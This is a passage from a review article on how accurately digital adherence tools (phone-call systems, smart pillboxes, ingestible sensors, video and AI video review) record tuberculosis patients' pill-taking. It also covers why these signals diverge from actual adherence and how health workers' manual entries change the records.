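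Zary and colleagues summarise the evidence on 99DOTS as a sensitivity of 70% to 94% and a specificity of 0% to 61%. The 0% comes from those two patients in Manila. The summary also omits the second analysis of the Indian cohort, which gave a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 70%, both outside these ranges. The reviewers did not pool the studies because their methods differed too much, but adding up the counts still shows how little data there is. The three cohorts contain 92 people with negative urine tests, 72 of them from India, and 55 of the 92 had not called.

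The reviewers rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, the lowest grade on their scale, because of a substantial risk of bias and large variation between studies. Researchers rarely chose participants at random, and in some places the participants had volunteered for a project to introduce the technology. The Manila study appeared only as a conference abstract, with too little detail to assess its quality. The consistency between India and Tanzania gives some reassurance about the negative predictive value, but neither study estimates specificity to within ten percentage points.

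More recent studies have produced much more data on whether patients send signals than on whether those signals are accurate. Alacapa and colleagues, for example, used engagement with labels and pillboxes in the ASCENT trials to judge whether patients and staff were using the technology as intended. The Argentine trial that supplied the photographs of home urine tests is better suited to measuring accuracy because it collected phone reports and urine tests from the same people. Iribarren, Rupp and colleagues (2026), in *User engagement in the tuberculosis treatment support tools intervention*, count about 23,000 daily reports of pill-taking through a phone app and over 2,300 photographs of urine strips. Researchers could estimate how often patients reported doses they had not taken by matching each strip to the reports from the preceding day. The estimate would cover only the people who kept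 sending photographs, though, and by day 180 half of the participants had gone at least four weeks without reporting a dose.

A trial in India may provide more data. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *A trial comparing digital tools to help tuberculosis patients complete their treatment*, lists 1,081 participants, up to three urine tests for each at randomly assigned times, and a completion date of 19 October 2026. If the investigators match those tests to the digital records, they could have several times as many comparisons as the 2020 study. They could also see whether the same patients repeatedly send signals without taking their pills.

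## Pillboxes, ingestible sensors and video compared with pill-taking

A smart pillbox automatically reports when it is opened, so it should prevent many of the false alarms that 99DOTS produces. Pillbox records have matched the reference test almost perfectly in some studies, but they did no better than chance in one.

### Five pillbox studies

Zary and colleagues tabulate five studies, whose main results are below.

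| Study | People | Reference test | Rule for "adherent" on the box's record | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2012 | 319 | Urine colour (rifampicin) | Opened in the last 24 hours | 100% | 95% |
| Tanzania, 2011 | 37 | Pill counts over six months | Opened for at least 95% of doses | 79% | 15% |
| Tanzania, 2011 | 37 | Pill counts over six months | Opened for every dose | 25% | 69% |
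| Indonesia, 2008 | 30 | Pill counts over four weeks | Opened for every dose | 75% | 80% |
| South African hospital, 2018 | 21 (489 doses) | Weekly pill counts | Opened for the dose | 99% | 100% |
| Preventive treatment, United States, 2023 | 513 | Pill counts and self-report | Opened for at least 11 of 12 weekly doses | 96% | 100% |
| Preventive treatment, South Africa, 2023 | 57 | Pill counts and self-report | Opened for at least 11 of 12 weekly doses | 54% | 100% |

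The Chinese study, by Huan and colleagues, is the best evidence in favour of pillboxes. Researchers made unannounced home visits and checked whether rifampicin had coloured the patients' urine. Of the 209 people with coloured urine, 208 had opened the box in the previous 24 hours. Of the 110 others, 105 had not. Only one of the 106 people whose boxes had stayed shut had therefore taken the medicine. In India, nearly eight in ten of the people flagged because they had not made their 99DOTS calls had taken theirs.

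This close agreement is surprising because the reference test is crude. When Meissner and colleagues checked urine for rifampicin in Uganda, none of their sensitivities or specificities exceeded 86%. If the test had performed like that in China, even a flawless pillbox would have disagreed with it for at least one patient in seven, but the two disagreed for only 6 of 319. Two methods with unrelated errors can agree that often only if both are accurate. Either urine colour worked much better in China, or the two readings were not independent, for example because the person judging the colour had already seen the box's record.

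The Tanzanian figures look poor mainly because the patients took their pills so reliably. Van den Boogaard, Lyimo and colleagues (2011), in *Electronic monitoring of treatment adherence and validation of alternative adherence measures*, followed 37 people to the end of treatment. All of them opened the box on at least 80% of days, so the comparison was between people who missed almost no days and people who missed slightly more. Thirty of the 37 met the 95% rule, but only ten had opened the box every day. For the same patients and boxes, changing the rule cut the sensitivity from 79% to 25%.

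The reference tests in Tanzania were also stricter than the pillbox. One wrong pill count at any refill visit, or one negative urine test out of four, classified a patient as non-adherent for the whole course, while the pillbox's 95% rule allowed about eight days without an opening. Repeated testing also increases the chance of wrongly flagging an adherent patient. If the isoniazid test wrongly flags 5.3% of adherent people each time, as it did in Rio de Janeiro, four tests will flag about 20% of people who never miss a dose.

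The small number of non-adherent patients makes these problems worse. By pill count, there were 13 in Tanzania and 10 in Indonesia, so a single patient changes the specificity by 8 to 10 percentage points.

In the hospital study, by contrast, the figures are excellent but come from very few missed doses. Bionghi, Daftary and colleagues (2018), in *Pilot evaluation of a second-generation electronic pill box for adherence to Bedaquiline*, gave 21 inpatients with drug-resistant tuberculosis and HIV a box that held a week's supply of one drug at a time. The patients took these pills unsupervised, and staff counted the remaining pills each week and found three missed doses out of 489. Patients mentioned none of the three when asked, but the box recorded no opening for any of them. It also recorded no opening for six doses that, according to the counts, patients had taken. The confidence interval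 for the specificity runs from 29% to 100%, and all three missed doses were of HIV drugs, so the study provides very little evidence about people at home who often miss tuberculosis pills.

### When the cap and the pill count disagree

In the largest pillbox study, people infected with tuberculosis but not ill took 12 weekly doses to prevent the disease. The bottle cap for one of the two medicines recorded each opening. Scott, Sadowski and colleagues, in *Using a medication event monitoring system to evaluate self-report and pill count*, counted treatment as complete if a person took at least 11 doses within 16 weeks. 537 of 665 people had done so according to pill counts and their own reports, and the cap records confirmed this for 497 of them.

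Of the 40 people whose caps recorded too few openings, 21 were at the single South African site, in Soweto. The caps there confirmed completion for 25 of 46 people (54%), compared with 395 of 412 in the United States (96%).

Zary and colleagues treat the pill count as the reference, so they count the cap's alarms for these 40 people as false. Scott and colleagues think the caps were more accurate and that pill counts and self-report overstated completion. If they are right, 44% of the Soweto participants finished treatment, rather than 81%. The participants may have taken out several weeks' pills at once and swallowed them on time, or they may have thrown pills away. A urine test could have helped distinguish these explanations, but the researchers chose not to collect biological samples. The odds of a discrepancy were three times as high for people who had enrolled with others from their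 household, some of whom may have taken pills from the same bottle.

Caps and self-report often differ by much less than they did in Soweto. *Agreement Between Measures of Adherence to Isoniazid Preventive Therapy* describes 301 people with HIV in Uganda who opened their bottles on a median of 28 days out of 30 and reported taking pills on 30.

The 100% specificity in the preventive study follows from its classification rules. Scott and colleagues allowed the cap's record to change a participant's status from completer to non-completer, but not the reverse. Anyone classed as a non-completer by pill count and self-report therefore remained one on the combined measure, and the cap's record could not wrongly reclassify them as a completer.

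Zary and colleagues suspect that short regimens and hospital care also made pillboxes look better than they would in ordinary use. Someone who opens a bottle 12 times in three months will rarely be travelling without it when a dose is due. Over the six-month course in Tanzania, eight of the 37 patients sometimes took out pills for later, usually to avoid carrying the bottle on a journey. Van den Boogaard and colleagues learned this by asking, and excluded the 42 days involved. A clinic that relied on the bottle alone would have counted 42 missed doses. Only one of the 37 patients had correctly understood what the bottle was for.

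Pillboxes have performed well in some studies, and the Chinese figures are far better than any for 99DOTS. But the review by Zary and colleagues contains no study that checked pillboxes against isoniazid tests at unannounced visits, as the Indian team did for 99DOTS, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. The reviewers rate the certainty of the pillbox evidence as very low.

### Boxes that never come back

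Accuracy figures cover only patients whose boxes produced a record. Kuhlin, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Adherence With an Oral 9-Month Regimen for Rifampicin-Resistant Tuberculosis*, followed 248 people at a referral hospital in South Africa's Eastern Cape. Staff had to download the data directly from each pillbox, and they got no usable data for 39 people (16%). They could not contact 21 of them, nine had forgotten the box, six had lost it, and data for the other three were missing for other reasons.

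Of these 39 people, 24 (62%) dropped out of treatment, compared with 50 of the 209 others (24%), and only eight completed it successfully. The median adherence of 72% from the pillbox records therefore probably overstates adherence in the whole group. Kuhlin and colleagues assumed that data lost through technical faults, or because treatment ended early, were unrelated to adherence. That is reasonable when a battery goes flat, but much less so when a patient drops out. In Tanzania, too, the three unreturned bottles belonged to one patient who had abandoned treatment and two who had died.

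How a study treats days without data can raise or lower its adherence estimate. Kuhlin and colleagues counted only days with a status signal from the box, so a broken box was not counted as a run of missed doses. Even among people with records, the typical pillbox had usable data for only 92% of days. In a Chinese trial, *Effectiveness of Electronic Reminders to Improve Medication Adherence in Tuberculosis Patients*, battery faults destroyed some data, which the researchers warn may have made adherence look worse than it was.

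Automatic transmission helps because nobody has to bring the box in. *The feasibility, acceptability, and preliminary impact of real-time monitors and SMS* reports a pilot trial with 63 people in Uganda in which the monitors sent 96% of the adherence data. China's programme used boxes that did not transmit in real time, and Wang, Shewade and colleagues (2020), in *Do electronic medication monitors improve tuberculosis treatment outcomes?*, cite an earlier study in which 25% of the adherence data were missing from its information system.

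### Sensors that patients swallow

Ingestible sensors have the best-supported accuracy figure of any device in the review, but it measures only how often they miss a dose that was taken, not how often they record one that wasn't. Belknap, Weis and colleagues (2013) tested an early prototype in patients with active tuberculosis in *Feasibility of an Ingestible Sensor-Based System for Monitoring Adherence to Tuberculosis Therapy*, and Browne and colleagues later tested the technology in a trial. Zary and colleagues extracted results for 30 people from the first study and 77 from the second. Staff watched each person swallow about ten doses over two to three weeks, and a patch on the person's body detected at least 95% of them. Belknap's co-authors included staff of the manufacturer, Proteus Digital Health.

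Every one of these tests began with a swallowed sensor, so the researchers could count how often the system missed a dose, but not how often it recorded a dose that the patient had not taken. The results therefore can't be used to calculate specificity. Accidental false records are probably rare because the sensor needs stomach fluid to switch on, but a patient could create one deliberately, for instance by giving both the patch and the pill to somebody else. To measure specificity, researchers would need patients who had verifiably skipped doses, or volunteers who tried to fool the system.

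A 95% detection rate produces a lot of unnecessary follow-up when patients rarely miss a dose, even if the system never records a dose that wasn't taken. Suppose patients take 980 of 1,000 prescribed doses. The system will leave blanks for 49 doses they took and for the 20 they missed, so only 29% of the blanks will be missed doses. A patient who takes all 182 doses of a six-month course will have about nine blanks. There will be more at home, because the tests measured how well the hardware works over a few weeks, not whether people keep wearing the patch for months.

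### What a reviewer can see on video

Zary and colleagues found no study that compared video with urine tests or pill counts. Researchers have instead compared different reviewers' judgements of the same clip. This comparison can show whether a reviewer is careless, but not whether the patient spat the pill out after the recording ended.

The most detailed comparison comes from Nanshan, a district of Shenzhen, China, where patients film themselves showing their pills, putting them in their mouths and swallowing. In *An Artificial Intelligence Supervision Program to Improve Video-Observed Therapy*, Guo, Bai and colleagues (2026) had tuberculosis specialists examine 7,237 of these videos. Community health workers had accepted all of them, but the specialists rejected 1,584 (22%) because at least one of the three actions was missing.

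Many of the rejected videos probably showed real doses. In 1,156 of them, the patient put the medicine in their mouth and swallowed, but had not first shown it to the camera. The other 428 videos (6% of the total) did not show the patient putting the medicine in their mouth or did not show them swallowing. So the health workers' specificity of 0% doesn't mean they overlooked 1,584 missed doses. But when a reviewer accepts every video, the review provides no information beyond the fact that a video arrived.

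The health workers spent a median of 17 seconds on each video and had up to 15 public health tasks. They also received payments for high adherence among their patients, which Guo and colleagues think may have influenced their judgements. Video review can be stricter, as it was in Alameda County.

### Software that reads the videos

Sekandi, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence to the Monitoring of Medication Adherence*, tested whether neural networks, programs that learn patterns from labelled examples, could review the videos. They began with 861 videos from 51 patients in Uganda and discarded 364 that were unclear, badly lit or damaged. Three annotators agreed that 405 of the remaining 497 showed pill-taking and 92 did not. The best network correctly classified 95% of the videos that showed pill-taking but only 55% of those that did not, so it wrongly accepted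 about 42 of the 92.

The network gives each video a score between 0 and 1, and these results come from accepting scores above 0.6. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased specificity to 67% but reduced sensitivity to 89%. Lowering it to 0.5 gave a specificity of 43% and a sensitivity of 97%.

The task would be harder in ordinary use, because the researchers had removed 42% of the videos, including those that most needed a second look by a human, and had picked out the most relevant frames by hand. Videos of the same patient could also appear in both the training and test data, so the network may partly have learned to recognise particular people or rooms.

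Guo and colleagues built a successor for Shenzhen. One part of the program detects the pills, and another tracks the patient's movements. They trained and tuned it on 8,000 videos, then tested it on the 7,237 that the specialists had reviewed. Its sensitivity was 88% and its specificity 73%. They compare that specificity with the Ugandan network's 55%, but the Ugandan network reached 67% when its threshold was set to give almost the same sensitivity as theirs. At similar sensitivity, the gain is therefore about five percentage points. The Shenzhen test was more demanding because it included poor-quality footage, but it excluded videos with other people or moving objects.

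The program was worse at detecting the more serious omission. It accepted 35% of the 428 videos that the specialists classed as missing the placing or swallowing of the pills, compared with 25% of those in which the patient had only failed to show the pills. Of the 1,822 videos it rejected, the specialists judged 671 (37%) to be complete. In routine use it rejected 29% of videos, and a health worker had to phone the patient about each rejected video. Other countries would have to retrain the program, which learned to recognise the red tablets and black-orange capsules used in China.

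### The price of getting closer to the swallow

Devices that record swallowing more directly tend to cost more and intrude more on the patient. Bionghi and colleagues interviewed 20 of their pillbox users, and none worried that the box would reveal their illness. Seven said the monitoring made them feel cared for.

Clinicians expect more resistance to ingestible sensors. In *Formative acceptance of ingestible biosensors to measure adherence to TB medications*, Vaz, Jose and colleagues (2022) showed a video about the technology to 50 people who manage tuberculosis patients in India, none of whom had used it. Three-quarters would recommend it, but 92% saw patients' acceptance as a barrier and 86% saw cost as one. Thirty-eight per cent thought it might intrude on patients' lives. When asked who should have access to the record, 76% chose the treating doctor and only 18% chose the patient. The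 survey did not include patients, who might accept the sensors more or less readily than the clinicians predicted.

Software can also read photographs of urine strips, so nobody has to film the patient. In a study that Zary and colleagues tabulate, such software agreed with research staff on 86% of positive tests and 91% of negative ones. But over a quarter of the strips that Lee and colleagues studied gave no clear result.

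Patients in Shenzhen had become reluctant to let the programme store recordings of them, so the new software deletes each video once it has accepted it. This protects patients' privacy, but it prevents staff from rechecking for videos that the software wrongly accepted. Guo and colleagues also decided against stricter filming rules that might catch people who spit pills out or swallow only part of a dose, because they expected patients to send fewer videos in response. About 40% of patients were already uploading fewer than 70% of their required videos.

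## Why patients' signals and pill-taking differ

When researchers in India compared 99DOTS calls with urine tests, 157 people had taken their pills without calling, and 28 appeared to have called without taking their pills. A better phone network could prevent some of the false alarms but not the false all-clears. Most of the evidence on what causes these errors comes from interviews. The most detailed are in *Explaining Differences in the Acceptability of 99DOTS* (Thomas, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which interviewed 62 patients and 31 health workers in the three Indian cities where the urine tests took place. Researchers with the ASCENT trials conducted similar interviews in Ethiopia, Tanzania and the Philippines. All four studies recruited patients who were still in treatment, so they provide little evidence about people who had dropped out.

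### Doses taken but not reported

99DOTS doesn't count calls from unregistered phones, which is a problem for patients who have to borrow a phone. One man in India couldn't call on days when his mother took the family phone out. He used his brother-in-law's phone instead, until his brother-in-law lost the SIM card. An older woman could call only when her son was at home, and he travelled for work. Chilala, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation outcomes of tuberculosis digital adherence technologies*, found eight studies of phone sharing in poorer countries, in which 4% to 50% of people shared a phone.

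Patients who have their own phone still need power, a signal and sometimes money to report a dose. For *Digital Adherence Technologies and Differentiated Care for Tuberculosis Treatment* (2024), Leung, Alacapa and colleagues interviewed 25 patients and 20 health workers and officials in the Philippines. Some phone companies there won't send even a free text unless the customer has at least one peso of credit, about two US cents. One patient worked in a factory that banned phones. For *Factors related to the utilization of digital adherence technologies in tuberculosis care* (2024), Gonçalves Tasca, Mganga and colleagues interviewed 19 patients and 22 health workers and other staff in Tanzania. When his phone had no charge, one patient took his pills but couldn't send the text. Others changed their SIM cards, and the nurse found out only when she followed up.

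Unlike a pillbox, which resends its log, a medication label is printed paper, so the patient's text is the only record of the dose. The patient can resend a lost text, but only if they realise it failed. Even then, the code on the labels in Ethiopia was valid for a week, so it didn't show which day's dose a late text referred to.

Pillbox records can take days to arrive. A health worker in India had to wait 72 hours for pillbox openings to appear on the screen, according to a quote in *Contextual factors influencing implementation of tuberculosis digital adherence technologies* (Bahukudumbi, Chilala and colleagues, 2025), a review of 66 reports on why patients and health workers do or don't use these devices.

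The central software can fail too. A nurse in Tanzania described days when every patient's calendar was red, but when she phoned the patients, they said they had taken their pills. An official in Mumbai knew of patients who had called and heard the thank-you message, but whose calls never appeared on the dashboard. Staff can easily recognise a fault that turns every calendar red at once, but they can't tell one patient's failed text from a skipped pill on the calendar.

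These errors worry patients. For *Facilitators and barriers to uptake of digital adherence technologies*, Shewamene, Belachew and colleagues (2024) interviewed 33 patients, 20 health workers and four national officials and other stakeholders in Ethiopia. Some patients sent the same text repeatedly when no confirmation came. Others received messages saying they had missed a dose they had taken. Some feared staff would think they were skipping pills, so they went to the clinic before their next appointment to explain.

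Patients with a working phone and a good signal may still not call. A district coordinator in Tanzania said that people using labels often forgot to text after taking their pills. In India, one patient fell asleep as soon as he took his medicine, and another was tired of calling every day. Some patients never understood what the calls were for. One woman threw away the leaflet about 99DOTS because she thought it was useless, then told staff that nobody had given her a number to call. Another patient thought the reminder texts came from the construction sites where his son worked.

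Pillboxes take less extra effort than 99DOTS or text messages, because patients have to open the box anyway to get their pills. Chilala and colleagues found that patients sent a signal on 61% of treatment days with 99DOTS, 81% with text messages and 87% with pillboxes. These differences may also reflect how the studies were done, since they come from different countries and some of the pillbox studies supplemented openings with pill counts. Some patients also stop using the box when their routine changes. One patient in Vietnam found it too cumbersome to take to work and carried the pills in a backpack instead.

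### Keeping the illness secret

Many patients hide their tuberculosis from the people they live with, and a daily signal makes that harder. Some of the Indian patients took their pills in the dark while their families slept, or left the house to take them. For the same reason, one patient could not phone 99DOTS, and a 51-year-old man hid from his children to make the call. The envelope around the pills also made them harder to hide. Without it, patients could cut a blister pack into small strips and hide them at home or carry them in a pocket.

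Thomas and colleagues expect a pillbox to be even harder to hide than an envelope. But stigma can also make patients prefer a device, because the usual alternative is a daily trip to a tuberculosis clinic, where neighbours may see them. Patients in the Philippines valued texting for this reason. Bahukudumbi and colleagues found 17 studies that linked devices to high or increased stigma and 14 that linked them to low or reduced stigma.

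Health workers and patients sometimes disagree about whether the devices expose patients. In Ethiopia, health workers worried that they would, but patients did not report this concern, and one said that most people took the pillbox for a lunch box. In Tanzania, a nurse said that young people were shy about carrying the box when they travelled. The patients most afraid of exposure may have refused the device or the interview. In the Philippines, researchers asked to interview two people who had chosen not to use a device, and both declined.

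The largest study to measure stigma from smart pillboxes is a South African trial with 2,469 adults (Jennings, Maraba and colleagues, 2025, *The effect of smart pillboxes on TB stigma among adults*). Everyone received a pillbox. Half of the clinics gave out boxes with alarms and had staff monitor them and follow up, while the other half gave out silent boxes. At the end of treatment, 4.9% of the people with alarmed boxes said that others had insulted them, gossiped about them or respected them less, compared with 3.0% of those with silent boxes.

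The researchers found no evidence that the alarmed box increased stigma, but they couldn't rule out a large increase. Comparing clinics, they estimated that stigma was 2.3 times as common with alarmed boxes (confidence interval 0.65 to 8.1). They also couldn't tell whether having any box increases stigma, because every group had one. They asked the follow-up questions only of people who had completed treatment, so the results exclude anyone who dropped out because of stigma.

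### Signals without a pill

In the urine-test study, Thomas and colleagues write that the 28 callers with negative tests "presumably" called without taking their pills. They inferred this, since nobody observed what these patients did. Some of the tests may have been wrong. Timing could also explain some cases, because the researchers counted calls made up to 48 hours before the visit, and about one person in six tests negative by 48 hours after a dose. For example, a patient could take a pill on Monday evening, report it truthfully, skip Tuesday's dose, and test negative on Wednesday evening.

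Sometimes someone other than the patient makes the calls. One woman in the Indian interviews took her tablets to work and left the envelope at home with her son, then asked him at night whether he had called. Another patient's daughter waited until the pack was empty and then called all its numbers at once. Neither family was necessarily trying to deceive anyone, and both patients may have taken every dose, but the calls would have been the same if they hadn't. Thomas and colleagues think that arrangements like these explain some of the false reports of adherence.

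There is little evidence of deliberate deception. A tuberculosis counsellor in Tamil Nadu suspected that patients might call "for our sake and throw out the tablets", but none of the patients quoted in the study described doing this. Bahukudumbi and colleagues found only one study in which patients' wish to please health workers had made the data inaccurate, compared with 12 in which the devices worked poorly. These counts don't show how common each problem is. Patients have much more reason to hide a faked dose from an interviewer than a bad phone signal, especially when they are interviewed at the clinic that treats them.

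A pillbox can also record openings unrelated to taking a pill. One patient in Ethiopia had already taken the day's medicine when the reminder alarm went off again, and opened the box more than once to stop it. The record for that day was correct because the patient had taken the dose. But a patient who hadn't taken the dose could silence the alarm the same way, and the box would still record one.

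### What patients will admit

Patients also conceal missed doses when asked directly, and how many do so depends on the question. Most of the 77 people in India with negative urine tests had probably missed a dose in the previous two or three days. A candid person would have admitted this if asked either when they had last missed a dose or whether they had missed any in the last four days. About 40 of the 77 admitted having missed a dose at some point, but only 18 admitted missing one in the previous four days. So about 22 admitted missing an earlier dose but not the recent one that the test suggested they had missed. A few of them may have been telling the truth, since the test is sometimes wrong.

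The wording probably matters because "When did you last miss a dose?" assumes that people miss doses and lets patients choose how far back to place the lapse. Someone who answers "a month ago" admits a past lapse but not a current one. The four-day question asks about recent days, so an honest answer may mean admitting a current problem. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers asked everyone both questions rather than randomly assigning each person one. Some patients may also have misremembered.

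### Why patients miss doses

The reasons people miss doses are mostly different from the reasons their signals are wrong. During the Indian home visits, 167 of 650 people said they had missed a dose at some point in their treatment. Subbaraman and colleagues let them give more than one reason:

| Reason for missing doses | Share of the 167 people |
|---|---|
| Travelling or away from home | 40% |
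| Forgot | 30% |
| Felt depressed | 23% |
| Ran out of pills | 21% |
| Wanted to avoid side effects | 17% |
| Symptoms had improved | 11% |
| Had too many pills to take | 10% |
| Did not want others to notice | 10% |

These reasons come only from people who were willing to admit a lapse. The urine tests don't depend on candour, and they suggest that the effort of collecting pills matters a great deal. Only two of the 110 people who could collect their refills in under half an hour had negative tests, compared with 16% of those who needed an hour or more. After adjusting for other differences, Subbaraman and colleagues estimate that the odds of non-adherence were nine times as high in the second group. The interval is wide, from 1.8 to 44, because so few people in the first group were non-adherent.

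More than half of the patients with HIV spent at least four hours collecting refills, while none of the other patients did. The programme had moved their tuberculosis drugs to HIV clinics so they could collect all their medicine in one place, but those clinics were usually further away. Non-adherence was also high among day labourers (19%), who may lose wages when they go to the clinic, and among people who drank alcohol (27%).

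A programme could help these patients by delivering their pills or paying their bus fares, but neither would improve their phone signal, and a better phone system wouldn't help somebody who has run out of pills. Reminders might help the 30% who forgot, but Subbaraman and colleagues point out that forgetting often results from depression, alcohol or difficulty getting refills, which a reminder doesn't address.

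Some circumstances can lead a patient either to miss a dose or to take it without sending a signal. A patient who is travelling may forget their pills, or may take the pills but leave the pillbox at home. Someone who is hiding the illness may skip a dose when relatives are around, or may take it and not call. The health worker sees the same red day whether or not the patient took the dose.

This makes it hard to interpret studies of who sends fewer signals. Tadesse, Cusinato and colleagues (2023), in *Risk factors for poor engagement with a smart pillbox adherence intervention*, followed 1,262 people in Ethiopia, whose pillboxes recorded no opening on 9% of treatment days. The rate of days without an opening was 28% higher among people with HIV than among people without it, 38% higher among single people living independently than among those living with their parents, and 21% lower in the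 wealthiest fifth than in the poorest. The groups with higher rates may have missed more pills, or they may have had more trouble with the box or the network. In the Indian study, patients with HIV called less and took their pills less often. Such findings can help a programme decide whom to contact, but the health worker still has to ask what went wrong.

### When missing a call has consequences

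Some health workers in India scolded patients for not calling. One scolded a woman who was fasting for Ramadan, got up at four in the morning and had no time to call. A 65-year-old woman had the same experience. Both said they were taking their pills regularly, so the scolding could only change whether they called. A patient who has stopped taking pills can also avoid a scolding by calling.

A home visit can feel like a punishment too. In the Philippines, the programme expected staff to visit patients who had missed two days in a row. Leung and colleagues think patients took their medicine partly to avoid these visits, which could have exposed their illness to the neighbours. If so, the prospect of a visit helped, but a patient could also avoid one by texting the code without taking the pill. The fear of exposure is reasonable. One man in India said that staff who came to his house had told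 others he had tuberculosis, and that he felt "unworthy to live" once people knew he had AIDS.

The Indian figures illustrate what such pressure might do. Of the 201 people who had not called, 157 had taken their pills and 44 had not. Suppose the pressure leads about half of each group to start calling, but nobody changes how they take their pills. The nurse's list then shrinks from 201 people to about 101, of whom 22 are non-adherent. She still finds about two non-adherent people in every ten she contacts, so she has no reason to notice anything wrong. The share of patients classified correctly even rises, from 69% to 78%. But the list now includes only 22 of the 72 non-adherent people, instead of 44.

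Incentives to call could have the same effect. Thomas and colleagues advise caution about paying patients to call, or returning patients who don't call to observed treatment at a clinic, because more non-adherent patients might then report doses they hadn't taken. AI developers face a similar risk if they train a model on the signal they use to monitor it.

When a patient doesn't call, staff can follow up without being punitive. An official in Mumbai described a woman who had not been calling and who told staff, when they contacted her, that the drugs were causing side effects. Other patients said calls from health workers made them feel cared for. If patients expect help when they miss a dose, they have less reason to hide it.

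Frequent false alarms can also make health workers less suspicious than they should be. A nurse in Tanzania said that patients with poor records might say the network had failed, they had forgotten or they had been in hospital. Any of these could be true, and the calendar gives her no way to check. Bahukudumbi and colleagues found that some health workers assumed that patients who weren't reporting doses were taking them. That would usually be right, but patients who had stopped taking their pills would get no help.

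## How health workers' corrections changed the record

When a patient sends no signal, a health worker is supposed to contact them and ask about the missing dose. If the patient reports having taken it, the health worker enters it by hand as a manual dose. Digital doses are those recorded by the patient's own call, text or box opening. Manual doses remove many false alarms, but they also let a patient who has stopped taking pills clear a red day by falsely reporting a dose.

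### How a red day turns green

The 99DOTS training manual used in India sets out a daily timetable. Patients who haven't called by 1 p.m. get a reminder, staff get an alert at 3 p.m., and the calendar turns red at midnight. Staff then phone or visit the patient. At refill appointments, they look at the empty blisters, ask patients why they haven't been calling, and update the record by hand if the patients have been taking the medicine. Staff can also prevent a common type of false alarm by registering up to four phone numbers for each patient.

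The ASCENT calendar showed digitally recorded doses in dark green and doses entered manually by health workers in light green. Days with no signal and no explanation were light red, and days when the patient admitted missing a dose were dark red. Alacapa and colleagues note that health workers relied on what patients told them for both the light green and the dark red entries. A nurse can tell from the shade which doses were reported by the patient, but not from a total that combines the two greens.

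The conversation behind an entry can be very short. A 35-year-old man told Thomas and colleagues that a health worker had phoned to ask, "Are you taking tablets correctly?" He said yes to the health worker, who told him to carry on and look after himself. He appreciated the call and may well have been taking his pills. But the question is easy to say yes to, and it isn't about any particular day.

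### Urine tests and manual doses in India

The best evidence on whether such entries are accurate comes from the Indian patients who gave urine samples during unannounced home visits. Thomas and colleagues analysed the same 597 people twice, first using only patients' calls and then adding health workers' entries. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| | Calls only | Calls and manual doses |
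|---|---|---|
| Adherent people classified as adherent (sensitivity) | 368 of 525 (70%) | 446 of 525 (85%) |
| Non-adherent people classified as non-adherent (specificity) | 44 of 72 (61%) | 28 of 72 (39%) |
| People still flagged | 201 | 107 |
| Flagged people who were non-adherent | 44 (22%) | 28 (26%) |
| All people classified correctly | 69% | 79% |

The entries cleared 94 people who had not called. Of these, 78 were taking their pills and 16 were not, so the record now misses 44 of the 72 non-adherent people, up from 28. A manager would probably still be pleased, because the list of flagged patients is half as long, a slightly larger share of the people on it need help, and overall accuracy is ten points higher.

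A manual dose was also much weaker evidence of adherence than a call. Of the people cleared by a health worker, 17% had negative urine tests, compared with 7% of those who had called, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. The rate for the whole group was 12%, so a patient with a manual dose was somewhat more likely to be non-adherent than a patient picked at random.

Health workers cleared half of the adherent people who had not called and 36% of the non-adherent ones. If they had picked 94 of the 201 names at random, they would have cleared about 21 non-adherent people instead of 16, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The 107 people they did not clear had not necessarily admitted to missing doses, because staff may never have reached some of them.

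Errors in the urine test don't change this result much. About 18% of the people cleared were actually non-adherent if the test wrongly flags 1% of adherent people, and about 14% if it wrongly flags 5.3%.

Subbaraman and colleagues found a larger effect with their own rule, which flags people with no recorded dose on at least two of three days. Adding manual doses cut the number of flagged people from 259 to 82. Sensitivity for detecting adherence rose from 61% to 89%, while specificity fell from 70% to 33%. Health workers cleared 72% of the flagged people who were taking their pills and 53% of those who weren't, which is better evidence that they learned something from the conversations. The area under the curve still fell from 0.65 to 0.61, because they cleared a larger share of all non-adherent people (25 of 67, or 37%) than of all adherent people (152 of 541, or 28%).

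Under the second rule, the entries removed about six false alarms for every non-adherent person they hid. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to the people who remain flagged. It could be worthwhile if each flag led to a home visit, but it is less so if the next step is a phone call, because the health worker has normally already spoken to the patient to make the entry. Subbaraman and colleagues point out that programmes use the record with manual doses in practice, so the 33% is closer to what a nurse experiences than the 70%.

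### Near-perfect records in Uganda

Doses entered manually by health workers can make up much of the record. Kiwanuka, Kityamuwesi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation, feasibility, and acceptability of 99DOTS-based supervision of treatment for drug-susceptible TB*, followed 462 people at 18 health facilities in Uganda. Median adherence was 58.4% based on patients' calls alone and 99.4% with health workers' entries included. With those entries, three-quarters of patients had at least 96.4% of their doses recorded as taken.

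Median adherence based on calls alone fell from 71.4% in the first month to 46.4% in the sixth, while the median including manual doses rose from 96.4% in the first month to 100% in the second and stayed there. A supervisor who saw only the combined record would not have known that patients were calling less.

A median near 100% is possible. In the drug trials that Imperial and colleagues pooled, more than three-quarters of people on the six-month regimen took every dose, though trial staff supervise patients closely. It is less clear how the Ugandan health workers knew which doses their patients had taken. They documented 1,356 phone calls, home visits and extra clinic visits. Their entries covered about 40% of the doses expected from 462 people. That is roughly 30,000 doses, or more than 20 for each documented contact. Of the 409 patients who at some point went more than three days without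 calling, 148 had no documented contact.

The health workers didn't necessarily make the doses up. The software only let them document contacts from January 2019, a month after the study began, and routine refill visits didn't count as extra contacts. One pill count at such a visit could account for a whole month of missing calls. Of the 22 health workers who answered a survey, 20 said they counted leftover pills at refills, 17 said they talked to patients by phone, 15 said they asked them at the clinic, and only three mentioned home visits. These are reasonable ways to check, but in India a quick estimate of remaining pills identified only about a fifth of the people with negative urine tests.

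Health workers elsewhere filled in far fewer doses. *Time Trend Analysis of Tuberculosis Treatment While Using Digital Adherence Technologies* (de Groot, Straetemans and colleagues, 2022) combined data from eleven projects in ten countries. Manual doses made up 21.6% of the doses recorded as taken by people with ordinary tuberculosis. Among projects using 99DOTS, the share was 3.6% in Bangladesh, 43.0% in Uganda, and 95% in a small Ethiopian project with nomadic and semi-nomadic herders. Definitions account for part of this variation, because some projects didn't use manual doses at all.

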